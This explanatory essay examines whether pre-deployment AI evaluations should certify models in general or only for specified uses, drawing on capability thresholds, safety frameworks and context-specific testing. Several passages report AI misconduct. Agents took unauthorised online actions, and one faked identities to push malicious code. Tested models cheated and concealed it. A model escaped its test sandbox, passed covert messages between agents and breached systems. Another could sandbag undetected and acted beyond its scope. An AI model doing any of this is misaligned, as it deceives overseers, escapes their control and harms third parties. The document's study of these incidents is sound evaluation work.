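# Should pre-deployment AI evaluations certify models in general or only for specified conditions of use?

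## What is a pre-deployment evaluation, and what would a certificate say?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer, a government body or an outside specialist runs on an AI model before its release. The testers want to know how much harm the model could cause, for instance by helping an amateur make a chemical weapon or break into a company's network, and whether the safeguards work. The developer can then hold the model back, add protections or release it as planned.

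People disagree about whether a good result should count as approval of the model for any use, or only for stated uses and users with stated protections in place. The choice is awkward because frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) can serve many purposes, while a conventional tool performs one specific task, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

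Developers test their own models, and since 2023 governments have set up institutes to test them independently. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park. It has reached agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to examine their models before deployment, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements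 Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Outside evaluators could play a larger role. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models for the US government, because these centres do not depend on developers for funding.

Evaluators depend on developers' consent for access to models, and political pressure can disrupt that access. The Straits Times, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the British institute new models before release, and then dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

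### The model and the AI system

A model is a trained network, defined by its weights, which are the numbers set during training. Most people use a model only as part of an AI system, which also includes the tools, filters, data and interface around the model. Singapore AISI, in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), calls the model the "core engine" and the system the complete product.

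The same weakness in a model can do different damage in different systems. Language models sometimes make things up, and in Singapore AISI's example, a general-purpose model may state a false historical fact, while a shop's customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. A system that can also act may pay out the wrong refund or report a refund that it never made. Singapore AISI therefore warns that ranking high on a public leaderboard does not guarantee that a model is fit for deployment. It advises evaluators to access the system the way its users will, with the same tools and filters switched on.

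Government testers often do the reverse. NIST explains that developers frequently give the American institute models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can examine their capabilities and risks thoroughly. A British test in July 2026 shows how much such a set-up can differ from the public product. 吕 (2026), in *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs on cybersecurity exercises. Of the 19 incidents on record, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainers into accepting it.

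The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off the providers' safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and outputs. It noted that the public gets the models under different conditions. The test is therefore weak evidence about the public products, but much better evidence about the models themselves and what anyone who runs them without the filters might face.

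### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to draw out its best performance. One common format is the "capture the flag" task, which the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes. Testers hide a piece of data, the flag, in a computer system. They connect the model to software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. A program then checks whether the model finds the flag.

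Even a plain finding about what a model can do depends on the conditions of the test. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, but failure proves less, because a better prompt, some extra training or better tools might have brought the ability out. The AI Security Institute concedes that its own methods still fall far short of what a motivated user could draw out of a model. It has since warned that readers should always interpret a cyber risk result in light of the computing budget behind it, as MLex reported in *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

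Some studies measure whether people do better at a task with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. Evaluators call the difference "uplift". There is still no settled way to measure it. The American guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a first public draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027. Specialists also disagree about how to classify these studies. The British institute counts them among its ordinary methods, while *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of real-world impact, which typically involve human subjects, from its definition of a capability evaluation.

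What a model can do differs from what it tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. The British institute tested this tendency by giving cybersecurity tasks to five leading models and watching for cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when the testers asked, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Testers cannot infer how often a model cheats from its ability score alone, because a very capable model might seldom cheat and a mediocre one might do so constantly.

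Safeguard tests examine the measures that limit harm from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, monitoring its users or checking who they are. An expert plays the attacker. One method, which the AI Security Institute calls scenario-based probing, breaks a scenario such as a particular crime into its known steps, and the expert tests how much the model will help with each. If the model complies with openly harmful requests, the developer learns where to strengthen the safeguards. The method covers a small area in detail. It takes a lot of human effort, and testers usually try each scenario only once.

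Time limits how thorough these evaluations can be. The British institute planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If the results were worrying, it would spend another week or two on closer manual work. If the jump in ability was large, it would then run full expert attacks, and perhaps human studies, over several weeks.

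### A sentence with four blanks

Suppose that someone wanted to turn such results into an approval. The approval would be a sentence with four blanks:

> Model version ____, in uses ____, under conditions ____, carries a risk of at most ____.

The model version seems the easiest entry on a certificate to fill in. Carro and colleagues ask evaluators to record the model's name and version, whether it is an original or a further-trained variant, and, where possible, its architecture and parameters. But a result can become outdated even if the version stays the same. The AI Security Institute would test again after a developer gives a released model web search or a longer context window, or after outsiders discover a new way around its safeguards. These events don't necessarily change the model's weights, so a careful certifier would at least date the certificate.

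The use named on a certificate can be as narrow as "answering customers' questions for a retailer" or as wide as "anything". Product regulators call this the intended purpose. The conditions cover who the users are, which tools the model can reach and which safeguards are running. Evaluators keep a similar record of the means of access, settings, tools and budget for their own tests, which Carro and colleagues call the operational context. If the conditions on the certificate differ from those of the test, the certifier needs to explain why the result still applies.

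Risk is the hardest entry to fill in, because tests produce scores and testers must then work out what risk those scores imply. For this they need what the AI Security Institute calls risk modelling, an account of the steps by which an ability, such as writing a certain kind of code, could lead to harm. There is also no universal pass mark. Singapore AISI suggests instead listing failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, and comparing the system with an earlier version, a similar system or a human doing the same job.

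To compare the two kinds of approval, let m be the model version and U the set of all its possible uses. Let R(m, u) be the highest risk from use u in any circumstances, whoever the user is and whether or not any safeguard is working. Let R(m, u | C) be the highest risk from the same use when conditions C hold, and let r be the most risk that the certifier will accept for a single use.

General certification means that R(m, u) ≤ r for every use u in U. Conditional approval means that R(m, u | C) ≤ r for every use u in U₀, a stated part of U.

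Conditional approval specifies the uses and conditions that general certification leaves open. General certification implies conditional approval. Any use u in U₀ is also in U, so under general certification R(m, u) is at most r. The circumstances in which C holds are a subset of all possible circumstances, so R(m, u | C) cannot exceed R(m, u) and is also at most r.

Conditional approval does not imply general certification. Suppose r is 1. A retailer's chatbot has a risk of 0.2 with a working filter and 3 without it, and using the model to search for flaws in other people's software has a risk of 8. Approving the model only for the filtered chatbot would be correct, but certifying it in general would be wrong because someone might use it to search for software flaws or remove the chatbot's filter.

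Refusing general certification therefore does not show that every use is unsafe. If "every use stays within the limit" is false, at least one use exceeds the limit, but the others may not. The filtered chatbot, for example, is as safe as before. The certifier may also refuse because it lacks evidence that all uses are acceptable, in which case the refusal does not show that any use is unacceptable.

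Nobody can list all the uses in U for a general-purpose model, so a certifier who checks them one by one will always be missing some evidence. But if the model lacks an ability that every route to some harm requires, the limit for that harm holds for all uses at once. Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which rules require stronger safeguards, depend on this kind of reasoning.

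### Do governments issue such certificates?

Neither the British nor the American institute presents its tests as certifying a model, whether in general or for specified conditions of use. The British AI Security Institute was more direct, judging the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", by which it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe. The trade association techUK (2024) had earlier reported that the institute was not a regulator and intended its evaluations as early warnings of potential harm, not as "stamps for a 'safe' or 'unsafe' system".

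Both statements date from before February 2025, when the institute took its present name, and the science has changed more since then than the institute's legal position. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said British policy still lacked statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, pre-release safety evidence and a power to stop. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended voluntary testing that summer without ruling out legislation, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

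There is little evidence of model certification in the United States. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements, guidelines and unclassified evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons as the institute's work, but does not mention approving models. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), adds a classified process for measuring cyber abilities. It also adds a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order's section on frontier models gives agencies no authority to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

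That clause does not rule out a voluntary certificate. The order creates one official label, "covered frontier model", but a model gets it for being capable enough at cyber tasks, so the label is closer to a warning than an approval. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and the Federation of American Scientists objects that the order does not publicly define the term. The White House settled the voluntary scheme in August 2026 but had not released its text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

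The American institute's work on government purchasing is the closest it comes to approving a model for a stated use. According to NIST, it has agreed with the General Services Administration, the federal buying agency, to support evaluation during procurement. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), an earlier review by NTIA, the telecommunications arm of the Commerce Department, shows why the use matters. It recommended compulsory audits for high-risk AI but acknowledged that deciding what counts as high risk "outside of specific deployment or use contexts is difficult".

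Buyers may still treat a government test as approval. Raconteur's *What the UK's AI Security Institute means for buyers not builders* describes procurement teams that may at first have taken the British institute's work as reassurance, and states that whoever deploys an AI service remains responsible for how it behaves. If readers assume that a test result covers any use under any conditions, they can end up treating it as a general certificate even though no one issued one.

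### When the model changes hands

The evidence has to establish less for conditional approval than for general certification, but somebody must keep C true. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or a contracted cloud company, so the developer can leave the filter on and close the accounts of users whose use falls outside U₀. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them without the filter and train them further. The American institute has assessed open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

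A condition of use is useful only if it still holds after the model changes hands. If the new holder drops the filter, the statement R(m, u | C) ≤ r is still true, but it no longer describes how the model is being used. The risk may then be as high as R(m, u), and the certifier set no limit on that.

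## Why test what a model can do, whatever it will be used for?

The main reason to test what a model can do, regardless of its provider's intended use, is that a limit on the model's own abilities would still hold after someone removed a filter.

Providers build many products on one model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Later that month, it extended Astra's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests, to cover dots, which are always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI (2026) describes dots as "built to handle everything", so listing that purpose on a certificate would do little to narrow the certified uses.

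People who want to do harm also ignore a model's intended purpose. Someone can try to break into a hospital's network with a coding assistant that was certified only for software development. The provider may lose control of the model entirely if thieves copy the weights or the provider publishes them.

Testing every use separately would take too long. If a certifier listed only 50 uses, ten kinds of user and eight sets of tools, there would be 4,000 combinations, and testing them at one a week would take about 77 years.

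In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane and colleagues (2023) made an early case for testing capabilities. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or it does not behave as intended. Its developer would then need very strong controls before deploying it. They also wanted to test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully, so they did not think capability tests were enough.

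### The inability argument

The inability argument is that if a model cannot do a harmful task even when skilled people try hard to make it, no use of the model can include that task. A certifier who accepts this argument does not need to know who the users are or which filters are running. The finding is about the weights, so it stays true if they are moved to another company's computers or stolen.

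OpenAI used to rely on this argument. In April 2025 it revised its policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The revised policy, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says that OpenAI had until then been confident in releasing its models because even the most advanced, without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company expected this to change soon, after which it would have to depend on safeguards.

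Safety that depends on safeguards can be lost when a model's weights are stolen. The thief gets the model without its filters and account checks, and although refusal training changes the weights themselves, further training can undo it.

The inability argument works only for harms that require some scarce ability. Almost any chatbot can invent a refund policy, so no test will prove that a model can't. The argument doesn't fit political persuasion either. OpenAI leaves persuasion out of the framework because the risks fall outside its definition of severe harm, and handles it through rules on how people may use its products. Much of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon is in getting fissile material and specialised equipment, so even if a model could explain a great deal about these weapons, most people still couldn't build one.

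### What "cannot" has to mean

Let S(m, e) be the best result that model m gives on a harmful task when someone makes effort e to draw it out. Effort here includes prompts, tools, computing budget and further training. Let T be the result at which the harm becomes practical, and let E be the set of all efforts that a real holder of the model could make. The inability claim is then:

> S(m, e) < T for every effort e in E.

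Testers can try only some of the efforts in E, so a model's failure at a task proves less about what it can do than a success would. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

Testers can conclude from a low score that a model is unable to do a harmful task only if Sₜ + g < T, where Sₜ is their best score, g is the most that a better-equipped person could add to it, and T is the score at which the harm becomes practical. Suppose that T is 60 and the testers reach 35. If further training and better tools could add at most 15, the model can score no higher than 50 and the conclusion holds. If next year's tools add another 12, the total is 62 and the conclusion fails, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

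Further training, called fine-tuning, produces a different model, so a finding about the original weights is of little use if a few days of training would add the missing ability. The finding has to cover every model that someone could cheaply make from the one tested. OpenAI matches its testing to the access it expects people to have, and would include fine-tuning if it planned to publish the weights. Some developers of open-weight models run worst-case tests of this sort. But someone who steals a hosted model can fine-tune it too, whatever access the developer planned to give. For a finding to still hold after a theft, testers would have to fine-tune hosted models as well. Otherwise, the developer must rely on its security to prevent theft.

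A model may also do worse on a test than it would in real conditions, which evaluators call sandbagging. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst firm's review of OpenAI's own published results, notes that under adversarial testing Astra could deliberately underperform without alerting even monitors built to catch it. OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by using testing methods that overcome it or by assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have scored. The possibility of sandbagging weakens a finding that a model cannot do something, but not a finding that it can, because the testers have watched the model do it.

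### A threshold framework, step by step

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from severe harms, which it defines as those that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks an area of ability if the ability could plausibly lead to severe harm and tests can measure it. The harm must also have been impossible with the tools available around 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it begins. Three areas meet these criteria, and each has a High capability threshold for abilities that significantly increase an existing risk and a Critical threshold for abilities that create a new kind of threat.

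| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish using connected equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
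| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for instance by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

These levels depend partly on assumptions about who uses the model and what other tools they have. The High level in biology and chemistry, for instance, is defined by how much the model helps a novice with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. Choosing a different user or a later comparison year might change whether the same model reaches that level.

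Before a release, testers run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its strongest settings and the best supporting software they have. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide whether the model has reached the level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts or a laboratory study. It also considers how sound the tests were, so a score alone does not decide the matter.

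If the model is below the High level, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI ordinarily extends that conclusion to models it later makes by fine-tuning or compressing the original, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability.

A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards good enough for the "proposed deployment". Staff list the ways severe harm could occur in that deployment, match each to a safeguard, measure how well the safeguard works and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or suggest different deployment conditions. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

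OpenAI therefore comes close to general certification for models below the High level, though this covers only three kinds of harm. It approves models above that level conditionally. It reconsiders its decision if conditions change so much that the earlier reports no longer apply, for example because it publishes the weights, lets customers fine-tune the model or adds major features.

The required safeguards can also become weaker while the model and the findings about its capabilities stay the same. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

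### Why a Critical model needs safeguards before release

At the High level, OpenAI's framework requires protection against misuse only when a model is released externally, although developers must secure the weights before then. At the Critical level, it requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. Withholding a model only keeps it from outside customers. An employee could still misuse it, someone could steal it, or it could act without authorisation during a test. It could most easily attack the developer's own systems, including those meant to contain it.

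日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model evaded controls and got out of its test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. The model wrote files to a service that stored software packages, using them to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. It also reached the internet through that service, then broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity.

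A rule that applied only at release would have done nothing here. But the incident also shows a weakness in basing safeguards on a capability estimate. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, cited in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If the estimate is too low, the developer leaves out safeguards that might have revealed the mistake.

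OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rework the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company had begun to require in the meantime. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. Staff should pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alarm of the most serious kind is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the next framework would show whether these emergency measures became permanent requirements.

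OpenAI does not appear to have published that next framework. On 28 September it was still working on one to codify its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. That document offers initial guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of continuing a training run. On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account of its current practice, *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

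The stages make approval more conditional than it was under the April 2025 text. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. When staff start using the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages, so safety depends less on isolation and more on the model's own behaviour. Research can also involve larger set-ups than the public gets, such as OpenAI's example of 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical question about fluid flow. The weights might be the same in all three stages, but reviewers have to consider different tools, users and dangers at each one.

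### The case of Astra

OpenAI began applying the Critical rules to Astra before it was sure that the model had reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that internal tests and expert assessments had left the company unable to rule out the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored all its work as an agent and paused any internal activity that did not meet the stricter controls. This was sensible because the tests gave only a lower bound on what Astra could do, and waiting for proof would have meant running a possibly Critical model under weaker rules.

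In later tests, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether it can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so they built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

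Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside company Irregular, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

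On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI says that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Its *Safety overview* (2026) repeats the qualification about tools and access. The finding therefore depends on a particular set-up, even though it seems to be about the model alone. The published benchmark results come from Daybreak Blue, a programme that gives wider access to people who defend computer systems, while ordinary users get a more restricted configuration.

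Even with this qualification, the finding is useful to people who want to know about the model in general. Testers can establish that a model can do something by finding one realistic set-up in which it does. Someone who stole the weights could probably supply their own tools. But the finding does not establish that an ordinary ChatGPT user could carry out the same attacks.

OpenAI still released Astra two days after the designation, after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. At first it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run for future versions of the model.

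Under the April 2025 text, OpenAI was to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The company also said in that text that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI introduced new requirements in August, but outsiders still have no revised framework to check them against, so they have to take the company's word that the requirements are enough.

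The evidence for the safeguards is also narrower than the evidence for the ability. On OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as filters and account monitoring, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%, and these depend on OpenAI hosting the model.

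The company also tested whether the models would attack surrounding systems when their assigned task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. However, the British institute found that Astra would still pursue actions outside its assigned scope, Futurum Group reports. One test can show that a model is able to build an attack, but a model that behaves well in one set-up may behave differently in another.

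Testing only for ability also treats people who defend systems and people who attack them alike, since both look for flaws. OpenAI warned that its safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but the task stops if the software is connected directly to the model. Capability tests can identify the danger, but deciding who should still have access requires information about users and uses.

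### Does a score measure an ability?

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, object to the way evaluators infer abilities from scores. Anyone who reads a score as evidence of a capability assumes a theory of what that capability is and how it shows up in a test, but evaluators rarely state the theory. Jo and Wilson suggest stating it first, as psychologists do when they design tests of human ability, and then estimating the ability with an explicit margin of uncertainty. They point out that small changes to a question can alter a model's performance.

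Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench and 38% on Irregular's challenges. The tests contain different tasks, so the scores do not contradict each other, but neither measures Astra's overall cyber capability. Two laboratories that each used a different one of these tests could place equally capable models on opposite sides of a threshold.

There is a good reply to this objection when a threshold describes an action. OpenAI defines its Critical level as the ability to do certain things, rather than as a test score, and treats its automated tests as proxies for that ability. When Astra builds an attack that takes over a real browser, evaluators can conclude that it has this ability without a theory of intelligence.

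The reply does not settle everything, because the Critical definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" well-protected critical systems. OpenAI's public examples come from a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. The company had to judge that Astra's skill would carry over from these to many critical systems, and that judgement is a small theory of capability. The theory is plausible, especially since Irregular's results also support it.

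The objection is much stronger when the claim is that a model cannot do something. Testers who see a model fail have no completed attack to show. They have to argue that their tasks represent the dangerous ability well enough for failure to be evidence that the model lacks it, and that no realistic improvement in prompts, tools or training would let the model succeed. General certification depends on such claims, so it needs the theory that evaluators usually leave out.

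### The American government's classified test

The United States has built its voluntary scheme around capabilities too. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is meant to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* names the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and NIST as the agencies building it. The "covered frontier model" label does not depend on a model's intended use or on dangerous ability in biology. The European Union also places duties on general-purpose models as such, but they are compulsory.

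Political bargaining shaped the American scheme. Trump put off signing for nearly two weeks because he feared that an earlier version would get in the way of America's lead over China, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. That version would have given the government 90 days with a model before release, but the final order allows up to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. The clause against mandatory licensing covers the "publication" and "distribution" of models, so the order doesn't empower agencies to require a permit before a developer publishes weights.

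Thirty days is enough for automated tests and some manual work. It might not be enough for the several weeks of expert attacks and human studies that the British institute planned for models with a large jump in ability.

Publishing the benchmark's tasks could help attackers or let developers train their models on the answers, so there are reasons to keep it secret. But when CBS News reported on the scheme in September, the White House had not released its text either, so outsiders could not tell whether the testers fine-tune models, which tools they use or how the government's level compares with OpenAI's Critical threshold. If a model does not get the label, a buyer cannot know how hard anyone tried to bring out its abilities.

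## Why might good test results not hold in a particular use?

A good test result may not hold in a particular use because the tasks, users or surrounding software differ from those in the test. Even if a hospital knew every detail of the American government's secret benchmark, it would still have to work out what the results meant for its own patients and staff.

Some researchers want evaluators to start from the setting where people will use the AI. They point out that a model often lacks the information to tell a harmful request from an innocent one, and that a model with excellent test scores may still do badly with real customers.

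### What the model doesn't see

The best-known version of this argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

A phishing email, for example, might tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. The text is harmless, and the malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker adds later. The attacker's request to the model could be identical to an honest project manager's, so the developer can only train the model to refuse both people or help both. Better refusal training doesn't solve this, because nothing in the request distinguishes the two people.

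Similarly, even a model that never stated a falsehood could summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading framing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

They accept that some outputs are harmful whatever anyone does with them, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model lacks the information to determine whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nude images, which inconveniences legitimate users fairly little, though blocking all emails would inconvenience them far more.

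Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They see little point in having red teams, the testers who play the attacker, check whether a particular model can be misused, since any model can be. In their view, red teams should instead build the strongest attacks they can, to give defenders early warning. They think outsiders should lead this work, because a developer that built a powerful attack it couldn't prevent would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a dangerous product.

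This programme still includes capability evaluations, but to forecast what attackers will be able to do rather than to approve models. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, makes the more modest objection that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

The phishing argument has also become weaker since 2024, when attackers had to do most of the malicious work themselves. If someone asks an AI agent to write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent can see the whole scheme and can refuse. A careful attacker can still divide the work between several accounts, so the argument applies more to skilled attackers than to careless ones.

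### Starting from the setting

Older kinds of AI are easier to test because they do one job. A bank can check a credit-scoring system by holding back some past loans, having the system predict who repaid, and comparing its predictions with what happened. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a test has an obvious target, covers the cases the system will meet, and gives the same result when other evaluators repeat it.

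A general-purpose model has no single job to test. Its developer trained it on a broad objective such as predicting the next word, so evaluators test general abilities such as reasoning. Scores on these tests are often poor predictors of how well the model will do a particular task. The risks also differ between uses. The same model may discriminate when it screens job applicants, reveal a client's secrets when it drafts legal documents, or produce something unsuitable when it writes children's stories.

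Wang and colleagues argue that a rule covering the model in all these uses has to leave out the details that make each use risky. Regulators then rely on features that every use shares, such as the model's size or the computing power used in training. The resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The researchers recommend that policymakers regulate uses and their effects, much as product regulators approve a device for an intended purpose, and consider the whole chain of events that leads to a harm.

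This criticism applies better to limits on computing power than to capability thresholds, which name specific dangerous abilities. But a capability threshold does not help an employer judge whether a model will treat job applicants fairly.

An employer would need a different kind of evaluation. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes how to prepare one, using the example of an imagined publicly owned railway with 1,000 employees. The railway wants to use AI to rank applicants for the job of rail operations controller, and recruiters can also question a chatbot about the applicants.

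Before choosing any tests, evaluators would interview the recruiters, hiring managers and senior leaders, read the company's policies and map how it hires now. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, whether they will lose skills by relying on it, and who will take the blame for a bad appointment. The evaluators would turn each worry into something they can observe and write up the results in a "Context Brief", which also lists the decisions to be made, the main uncertainties and the evidence needed.

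The brief separates what evaluators can learn from the model's outputs from what they can learn only by watching people work. For example, a recruiter under time pressure may read only the applications that a ranking tool puts at the top of the list. An evaluator could check every score the model gave and still not discover that nobody had opened the others.

The railway example illustrates how much of the relevant evidence comes from the workplace. It was not a trial, so it does not show that evaluators who write such briefs predict failures better.

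Singapore AISI recommends testing a medical documentation system with clinician-patient summaries rather than multiple-choice questions. It also advises evaluators to vary the phrasing of user requests and to include any memory of earlier sessions that could affect the system's answers. For agents, it recommends comparing what the agent did with what it claims to have done.

### When the mix of cases changes

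Even if a model is equally good at each kind of task in the test and in use, its overall failure rate can change. Suppose that a customer-service model fails on 1% of routine questions and 20% of hard ones. On a test with 90% routine and 10% hard questions, its failure rate is:

> 0.90 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.9%

A company whose customers mostly write in with complicated complaints might receive equal numbers of routine and hard questions. Its failure rate would be:

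> 0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 20% = 10.5%

The same model would fail more than three times as often in the company's use as it did in the test. In general, if h is the share of hard questions, the failure rate is 1% + 19% × h. A certifier who accepts failure rates up to 5% could approve the model for uses in which no more than about 21% of questions are hard.

The mix of routine and hard questions can also change which model is better. Suppose a rival model fails on 3% of routine questions and 8% of hard ones.

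| Share of hard questions | First model's failure rate | Rival's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 5.5% |

If half of a company's questions were hard, choosing the winner of the first test would give it nearly twice as many failures as choosing the best alternative.

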